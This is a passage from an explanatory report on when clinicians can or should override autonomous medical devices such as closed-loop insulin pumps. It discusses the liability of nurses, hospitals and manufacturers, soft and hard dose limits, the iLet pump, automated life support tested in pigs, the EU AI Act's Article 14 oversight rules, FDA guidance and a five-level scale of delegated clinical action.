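According to the liability-sink view, the nurse is the obvious target for blame because they were the last person who could have acted and the only one the family has met. The opposing view is that the nurse had authority over the pump and is accountable for the patient. Which view is more convincing depends on what the nurse knew and who controlled the things that went wrong. The table assesses moral rather than legal responsibility in four versions of the case.

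| What happened | Could the nurse have known and acted? | Who had most control over the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The pump gave no alarm | No, unless a check was due | The manufacturer, which designed the sensor and the alarms |
| The alarm sounded, but nobody could hear it from the other bed | No | The manufacturer and the hospital |
| The nurse heard it while resuscitating the other patient | Knew, but couldn't safely leave | The hospital, which set the staffing |
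| The nurse heard it and finished a routine task first | Yes | The nurse, together with whoever was responsible for the sensor fault |

The override makes the nurse responsible for much of the harm only in the last version, because that is the only version in which the nurse could clearly have intervened in time.

If accountability should go with authority, as supporters of bedside accountability argue, then the manufacturer and the hospital share responsibility with the nurse. The manufacturer had authority over the alarm, and the hospital decided how many patients the nurse had.

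The patient still needs a particular person to respond. The nurse should have to explain what happened, treat the low blood sugar and say whether anyone was covering the bed. But a hospital can ask for that account without assuming that the nurse must also pay damages or accept punishment.

### Blame for following and for refusing

In US experiments, lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable if the physicians had rejected AI advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that tested whether this extends to legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors. They conclude from their cross-national evidence that following AI advice can reduce a physician's liability.

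This evidence is indirect, because rejecting advice is an alert override, not a takeover. If it carries over to treatment devices, a nurse could be blamed for leaving a pump on when it was wrong, or for switching it off if the patient then does badly. After a bad outcome, observers can easily imagine that the other choice would have worked. Dinerstein mentions that courts in aviation cases have held people liable both for using an autopilot and for not using one.

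The manual-mode results give clinicians a reason to override defensively. A nurse who expects blame for anything the pump does may switch to manual at the first doubt, mainly to show that they acted. Lawton and colleagues expect that many clinicians may turn such systems off. If the device is reliable, turning it off means worse treatment for most patients.

The juror results encourage the opposite habit. A nurse who expects an investigator to side with the machine may leave it running even when the patient looks unwell. This pressure could be the stronger one with a well-established device, because an override creates a record with a time and perhaps a name, while leaving the pump alone often creates none. Leaving the device running is also the more dangerous habit when its errors are rare but large.

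The experiments recorded what observers thought, so they can't show how often clinicians would behave either way. A hospital could weaken both incentives by judging staff on what they knew and checked at the time. If a nurse tests the patient's blood with a meter and writes down the result, that record supports the nurse's decision whether or not they override the device.

Manufacturers also have an incentive to add a manual mode if it shifts blame from them to users, even when users could rarely switch to it in time.

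### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association, or AMA, the largest US doctors' organisation, announced a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It called for "clear accountability" to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The framework covers decisions, actions and failures involving AI in care, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

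The AMA's framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its reasoning that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the AI's development and deployment. This is close to the liability-sink argument. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such clauses can make the customer cover the vendor's losses, so a hospital might pay for a fault in the vendor's own product.

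*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further two weeks later, asking for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the product's use.

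When a device has an override, the protection depends heavily on the words "as intended". If a pump's instructions tell the user to watch the patient and step in when treatment goes wrong, a manufacturer could argue that anyone who failed to step in wasn't using the pump as intended. Clinicians would then lose the protection when they most need it. The proposal, as reported, protects physicians, but the person next to an insulin pump is usually a nurse.

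The AMA announced that its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be an assistive tool overseen by physicians, not "an autonomous decision-maker". Another AMA document states that physicians "remain responsible" for weighing evidence and risks and making decisions that suit the patient. These positions are compatible if physicians answer for their own judgement and companies for their products, though critics could accuse the AMA of wanting authority without liability. The positions are harder to reconcile when an autonomous device makes the judgement and the physician can only interrupt it.

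Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade association opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### A contract that left the decision to the doctors

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), decided in May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a contract that gave clinicians the final decision. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening in 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test data to HeartWise, whose software produced a report that put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. He died weeks later of an inherited heart condition.

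HeartWise's licence agreement stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court upheld a ruling, made without a trial, that rejected the widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. Bettelheim attributes the result to that agreement, but it was only part of the court's reasoning. The widow had accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to diagnose, which were the doctors' tasks. She hadn't alleged that it entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and had no evidence of either. Her own heart specialist said he wasn't criticising HeartWise.

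The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had advertised the screening. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors, but for a procedural reason: nobody had properly put those claims before the lower court. It didn't decide who was to blame for the death.

The case gives limited support for the idea that a similar clause, backed by an override button, would protect a pump manufacturer. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets, but an autonomous pump chooses the dose and delivers it. A patient who claimed that the pump had calculated the wrong dose would be criticising the manufacturer's part of the work, however the contract described the nurse's authority.

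### What a device log can prove

A log could settle some questions about the insulin overdose, such as whether an alarm sounded and when somebody responded. If no alarm sounded, that would help the nurse's case, but if one sounded for 11 minutes before anyone responded, the hospital and the nurse would both have to explain the delay.

The log can't show whether the nurse heard the alarm, or that the other patient had stopped breathing. It may not show the original fault either. If the sensor drifted, the log would show blood sugar falling to the target, because it stores the sensor's false readings. To prove the drift, an investigator would need a separate measurement from around the same time, such as a laboratory sample. The pump's clock also has to match the ward's records. If it is five minutes ahead, an alarm that sounded before the nurse left can appear to have sounded afterwards.

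An accurate log can also mislead investigators about who was in control. Lawton and colleagues cite evidence that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. A report that listed only the mode at impact would show the human in control. A pump that switches to manual just as the patient collapses would create the same impression, so investigators need the readings and warnings from well before the handover.

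It is harder still to prove that an earlier override would have prevented the harm. An expert would have to use a model of the patient to estimate what would have happened, and the best model may belong to the manufacturer, which may also be the defendant.

A patient who blames the software for an overdose needs a log that records the software version, the controller's settings and the data used for each dose, as well as alarms and button presses. These records matter most for a pump that keeps learning, because it may calculate doses differently by the time an expert examines it.

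## When should a device limit or refuse an override, and what do the rules require?

A nurse who can change any setting on an insulin pump can correct the pump's mistakes, but can also type 40 units an hour instead of 4.0. Limiting what the nurse can enter guards against such typing errors, but will sometimes block a dose the patient needs.

Existing devices handle this conflict differently. The blood-pressure controller in the Lyon trial let staff take over at any time. Many hospital infusion pumps combine soft and hard dose limits. The iLet, a closed-loop insulin pump, lets its user change very few settings.

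### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

A smart infusion pump has a drug library, which lists the dose limits the hospital has chosen for each drug, and its software compares each programmed dose with those limits. According to Giuliano's *From Bedside to Design Bench*, these pumps deliver about 1.7 billion infusions a year.

Suppose a hospital sets a soft limit of 10 units of insulin an hour and a hard limit of 20. If the nurse enters 12, the pump displays a warning, and the nurse can confirm or correct the rate. If the nurse enters 40, the pump won't start until someone enters a rate within the hard limit. These pumps deliver what a person has programmed, so they are indirect evidence about autonomous devices. On an autonomous pump, the same limits could apply to the controller's decisions as well as the nurse's.

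Hospital logs have often shown nurses overriding most soft-limit warnings. Whether this is alarming depends on where the hospital has set the limit. The table compares two possible soft limits, using made-up numbers for 1,000 infusions, 10 of which nurses programmed wrongly.

| | Low soft limit | Higher soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about wrong doses | 8 | 7 |
| Warnings about correct doses | 50 | 10 |
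| Share of warnings that nurses should override | 86% | 59% |

With the low limit, nurses who judged every warning perfectly would override 86% of them. Nurses who overrode every warning without reading it would also be right 86% of the time, but all eight errors would reach patients. The override rates in the log would be 86% and 100%, and a busy manager could easily miss the difference in behavior. A pharmacist would have to compare each overridden dose with the prescription and the patient's condition at the time to find out how many overrides were appropriate.

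The higher limit misses one more error, but nurses get 17 warnings instead of 58 and have more reason to read them. Giuliano advises hospitals to search their alarm logs for frequent alarms of little value and to adjust the thresholds for each clinical area.

Hard limits prevent the worst typing errors even if nobody reads the warning, as long as staff use the drug library. In a trial that Rothschild and colleagues published in 2005, heart-surgery units at a Boston hospital used smart pumps with the dose warnings alternately on and off. Serious medication errors were no rarer with the warnings on (2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days, against 2.03 with them off, a difference that could be due to chance). Nurses had bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions. Giuliano considers it established that the software can help nurses reduce errors, but lists complicated programming and frequent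 irrelevant alarms among the pumps' problems.

A nurse can bypass the library by programming a plain rate without naming the drug, but the pump then has no limits to apply. A nurse who does this to give 22 units an hour instead of 20 also loses the protection against typing 220 by mistake. Staff are tempted to do this in cases like the hospital educator's example, in which a patient's blood sugar is still 25 millimoles per litre at the highest rate the regime allows. Users of closed-loop systems find workarounds too. Two adults in the New Zealand trial entered carbohydrates they hadn't eaten to get more insulin.

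A hard limit needs an official way to exceed it. A hospital could let a nurse do so with approval from a pharmacist or senior doctor, which would leave a record and keep the rest of the protection in place. The Imperial College simulation provides some indirect support for this, since junior physicians made up for the errors they missed by asking for a second opinion more often. But approval takes time, and at night the second person may be asleep or inclined to agree with whatever the nurse proposes.

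### The iLet, a pump with few settings

On most insulin pumps, the user or a clinician sets the background rate, the amount of insulin for each gram of carbohydrate, and the size of a correction dose. The iLet pump has none of these settings. The user enters a body weight at the start, and the pump works out the doses and keeps adapting them. At meals, the user tells the pump whether the meal is about the usual size, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates.

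The user can also set the glucose target to the usual 120 mg/dL (6.7 millimoles per litre) or slightly lower or higher, enter a meter reading if the sensor fails, and take the pump off at any time. But the user can't order a correction dose when a reading looks too high. If the user injects insulin separately, the pump can't account for that dose, as with the nurse's second syringe.

The main trial, published by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group in 2022, randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 with type 1 diabetes to the iLet or to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over about three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. People using the iLet also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. Severe low blood sugar occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years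 with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023. The trial shows that many people can do well with few settings, including people who had been managing their own doses. It can't show that removing the settings helped, because the comparison group used different devices and algorithms. A fair test would give everyone the iLet's algorithm and let half adjust it.

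The iLet is close to the cautious, unmodifiable algorithm that clinicians in Farrington and colleagues' study feared, at least for some patients. Someone who already controls their blood sugar tightly by hand could do worse on a pump that aims for a safe average. The British users in Lawton and colleagues' study wanted to adjust their system in advance for a busy day or hard exercise, and raising the iLet's target slightly is a crude way to do that. People may also lose track of their own doses, which matters if the pump breaks and they have to go back to injections.

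These objections are weaker for people who find carbohydrate counting impossible or who keep overriding out of fear. In that study, one child's blood sugar improved after the family stopped interfering, and the parent might have been better off with fewer settings from the start.

### Life support without human intervention

In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) barred people from changing the treatment a computer controlled, but they tested this only on three healthy pigs. Each pig spent 72 hours under anaesthesia on a ventilator while the computer managed its fluids, blood glucose, calcium, blood acidity and exhaled carbon dioxide.

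Four of the five controllers used fuzzy logic, which sorts a measurement into overlapping classes (here from "critically low" to "critically high") and calculates a correction from its class and its direction of change. The carbon dioxide controller adjusted the breathing rate based on a five-minute average. The system measured glucose, calcium and acidity from blood samples taken every two hours. The computer also briefly raised the pressure in the pig's lungs and gave more fluid if the blood pressure changed a lot in response.

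Nobody needed to step in. The table shows how often each measurement was in the normal range.

| Measurement | Share in the normal range |
|---|---|
| Glucose | 98% |
| Carbon dioxide in the breath | 98% |
| Base excess, a measure of acidity | 89% |
| Calcium | 73% |

Klingert and colleagues compare the glucose result with an average of 71% in studies of the artificial pancreas. The comparison favors the pigs' system because the pigs were healthy and didn't eat. The controller also gave them sugar instead of insulin, so it couldn't cause the low blood sugar that makes insulin dangerous. It weighted deviations above and below the target equally, which would be a poor design for a system that delivers insulin.

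Despite the ban on intervention, people still turned the pigs on a fixed schedule, cleared their airways, and adjusted a blood thinner under the protocol after a clotting test every six hours. Turning a pig also affected the automatic treatment, because the system gave much more fluid when the animal lay on its back. Anaesthesia and the oxygen setting stayed fixed, so the test didn't cover two of the harder problems in intensive care.

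The researchers imposed the ban partly to see how the controllers affected one another, and they don't propose it for hospitals. They write that caregivers' knowledge would still matter during technical failures and when a patient's condition changes quickly. None of the pigs had the sudden blood loss that probably caused Sriram and colleagues' blood-pressure controller to fail in one animal. The study therefore shows that several controllers can run together without help for three days in stable animals, which is useful for the routine care of stable patients, but it provides almost no evidence about whether refusing help would be safe in an emergency.

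### Discretion and the errors it lets in

The argument for letting clinicians override a device's limits is that designers set those limits without knowing the patient. A hospital can set an insulin limit high enough for nearly everyone and then treat a patient on steroids and adrenaline who needs twice as much. Limits become less useful as patients become more unusual, and a clinician at the bedside may be the only person who can recognise an exception.

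A nurse who has misread a decimal point may feel just as sure of the dose as one who has spotted a real exception. Any override available to the second nurse is also available to the first, unless it requires something a mistaken person is unlikely to have, such as a second measurement or a colleague's agreement. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation to a military audience by FDA official Heather Agler (2026), lists fewer human errors among the main benefits of autonomy, especially where staff are under stress or short of resources.

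How to weigh these arguments depends partly on how fast harm can happen. Agler's examples of autonomy include implanted heart devices that correct abnormal rhythms. A defibrillator may have to give a shock within seconds, so waiting for a doctor's approval would defeat its purpose. That speed also makes an override less useful because, as Agler warns, a device may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. The device's own checks therefore have to protect against a wrong first shock. Clinicians can still hold a magnet over most defibrillators to prevent further shocks, which helps a patient whose device keeps misreading a harmless rhythm.

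Reversibility also matters. The effect of a needless increase in norepinephrine wears off within minutes once someone reverses it, but an insulin injection acts for hours and a surgical cut is permanent. When an action can't be reversed, asking for confirmation beforehand is more useful than offering a stop button afterwards. This applies to people's actions as well as the machine's, so there is better reason for a pump to block a huge extra dose of insulin than a brief change in a short-acting drug.

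A device shouldn't block an override because of a measurement it can't check. Suppose a drifting sensor reads 15 millimoles per litre when the patient's blood sugar is really 3. If the pump relied on that reading to stop a nurse from suspending insulin, it would keep delivering insulin to a patient whose blood sugar was already too low. The pump could instead let the nurse suspend insulin at any time, but require a meter reading before accepting an unusually large dose.

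Finally, wide override limits require someone present who can use them well. They make more sense for an experienced intensive-care nurse than for a relative who has just learned to use a pump at home. Agler expects automatic ventilation to let each caregiver manage more patients in a pandemic, but those caregivers would also have less time to notice a ventilator's error. In the break-even calculation, wide discretion helps when clinicians catch many errors and override few correct decisions, and a hospital can't assume either from a job title.

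These considerations favour different rules for stopping automatic control and for increasing the dose. Clinicians should nearly always be able to stop automatic control, provided that the device then continues at a safe fixed rate if the patient depends on the drug. Large dose increases should have a hard limit that clinicians can override quickly, with each override recorded. For norepinephrine, a sudden drop in the dose can be as dangerous as a large increase and may also need a warning. None of the trials has compared these rules with simpler ones, so they are a design judgement and could be wrong for some drugs.

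### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most explicit rule on overrides. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems and requires manufacturers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

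- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state"

The last item fits medical devices better than a simple stop-button requirement would, because the safe state for a patient in shock might be a fixed infusion rate instead of no infusion. Nothing in the list gives the user unlimited power over the dose. A pump could probably keep its hard limits, since the nurse could still leave automatic mode and treat the patient another way. A hospital device that nobody could interrupt would be much harder to defend.

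Article 14 of the Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and it has no equivalent requirement for a dangerous dose.

How the article applies to a pump at home is less clear. The Act places many of its duties on "deployers", such as hospitals, a term that excludes people who use a system for personal purposes. A patient with an insulin pump may therefore be the person best placed to override it, yet not someone a deployer has assigned to oversee it.

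Not every closed-loop device counts as AI under the Act either. Its introductory text says the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically follow rules written entirely by people. A blood-pressure controller that adds up three terms with fixed weights may therefore fall outside the definition, while a pump that learns a patient's insulin needs from data is much more likely to fall within it. A nurse could use both on the same ward and reasonably expect the same legal protection with each.

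### When the European rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. The earlier date was 2 August 2027.

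The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for the vast majority. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, but the final compromise kept them under both device law and the AI rules. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only adds convenience or automation no longer makes a device high-risk by itself. A manufacturer could hardly use this exception for software that sets insulin doses, because a malfunction would endanger the patient.

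According to another law firm, Cobalt, the new requirements will apply to devices already on the market in August 2028 only if their design changes substantially after that date, and the regulation doesn't define "substantially". A hospital could therefore still be using pumps in the 2030s that never had to meet Article 14. Software updates are frequent, and nobody can yet say which one would bring an older pump under the rule.

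The requirement could also shrink before it takes effect. The European Union has given the Commission power to limit particular duties under the AI Act where device law already protects patients equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the proposal would keep AI medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, including Article 14, while letting the Commission add specific rules later. The duty to provide an override would then come mainly from device law and its standards.

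Manufacturers who want to prepare have little technical detail to work from. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Until a standard covers human oversight, each company has to decide for itself what counts as a proportionate override.

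### Do clinicians have a right to override?

A rule that devices must have an override doesn't give nurses a right to use it. Article 14 of the Act puts a duty on the manufacturer, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 comes closer to giving nurses a right, because a hospital that told them never to touch the stop button would struggle to show that they had authority. But in a disciplinary hearing, a nurse would have to rely on the hospital's duty, because the article gives nurses no personal right.

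In 2024, California passed a law that bars health insurers from using AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional has to make that decision. The law protects clinical judgement about insurance coverage, but it doesn't give clinicians a right to switch off a pump. The AMA's policies on physician oversight show what doctors want, but they don't bind hospitals or manufacturers.

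A personal right to override would protect a nurse who switched off a device in good faith and turned out to be wrong. It would also make it harder for a hospital to stop someone who routinely overrides a device that works well. A narrower right might work better. It would cover clinicians who first checked the patient or the reading and recorded why they acted, with an exception for emergencies that leave no time to check.

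### Technical standards and FDA

The division into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring comes from IEC TR 60601-4-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's 2017 report on degrees of autonomy. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements, but it is useful for describing an override exactly. An iLet user does little of the selecting but can still monitor, and can end the execution by taking the pump off. When a nurse overrides a soft limit, the nurse does the selecting and the pump executes.

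IEC 60601-1-10 and FDA's 2023 guidance remain more relevant to closed-loop devices because they directly address fallback and takeover. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may mean it needs premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route, and recommends that companies talk to the agency early. A manufacturer could be tempted to avoid premarket approval by leaving a person nominally in charge, even if that person had little time to act.

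The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. Kelly reports that the 50-page draft covers instrument motion and position control, system stability, training and latency, which is the delay between a command and the robot's response. Latency limits what an override can do. If an instrument is moving at 10 millimetres a second and the stop command takes half a second to arrive, the instrument travels another 5 millimetres, enough to cut a vessel. The surgeon's reaction time adds to the delay.

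FDA also held a workshop on autonomous and remote-controlled robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the aim was to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients to help evaluate benefits and risks. Workshops don't create rules, so this one hasn't changed what manufacturers must provide. FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

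Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but the autonomy used on patients is still modest. One of Agler's examples is the Maestro system, which moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture. A poor camera view delays the surgeon only briefly, but a robot that cut by itself could do permanent damage before anyone reacted.

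FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* describes a discussion paper that would rate each function on two scales. The first is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The second is how independently the function operates, from giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The discussion paper treats harm as more likely as autonomy increases, because there is less oversight. Comments were due by 19 October 2026 (FDA, 2026).

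If this framework became a rule, manufacturers would want their devices to count as supervised. An override alone shouldn't qualify a device, because one with a stop button and nobody nearby is autonomous in practice. A regulator would need evidence that a professional watches the device and can step in.

### Five levels of delegated action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a scale based mainly on who authorises an action. Liu and Liu wrote it for AI that supports clinical decisions, including software that prepares orders, so applying it to an insulin pump takes some interpretation. The examples in the table are illustrative.

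| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What it could mean for insulin |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows a blood sugar trend |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests a rate, and the nurse programmes the pump |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the change, and the pump makes it once the nurse confirms |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The pump changes the rate within set limits without asking |
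| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The pump develops and revises the patient's protocol over time |

The biggest change for an override comes between A2 and A3. At A2, the nurse can refuse a change before it reaches the patient, whereas at A3 the pump has already acted and the nurse can only stop or reverse the change. The Istanbul nurse who wanted to answer "Do it" or "Do not do it" was asking for A2. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be informed and specific to the case, so pressing a confirm button by habit wouldn't count.

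They classify each task and action separately instead of giving the whole device one level. This suits pumps with limits, because the same pump could change the rate by itself between 2 and 10 units an hour (A3) but need a nurse's confirmation to go higher (A2). A single grade for the device would hide that difference, which the nurse needs to know at the bedside.

Liu and Liu would also have hospitals keep an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the system may do and under what conditions, similar to the rules for nurses and doctors. That authority would need a safety case with evidence from the place where the system is used. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital or the system would withhold the action, suspend it or drop to a lower level of automation. For example, if an insulin pump's sensor reading is doubtful, a nurse might have to confirm each change until someone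 has checked the reading with a meter.

The proposal is a viewpoint article, and its examples show how to classify a system but do not test whether the system is safe. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether different people would assign the same levels, how much work the scheme would create and how it would affect care. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could keep a task at A1 or A2 permanently.
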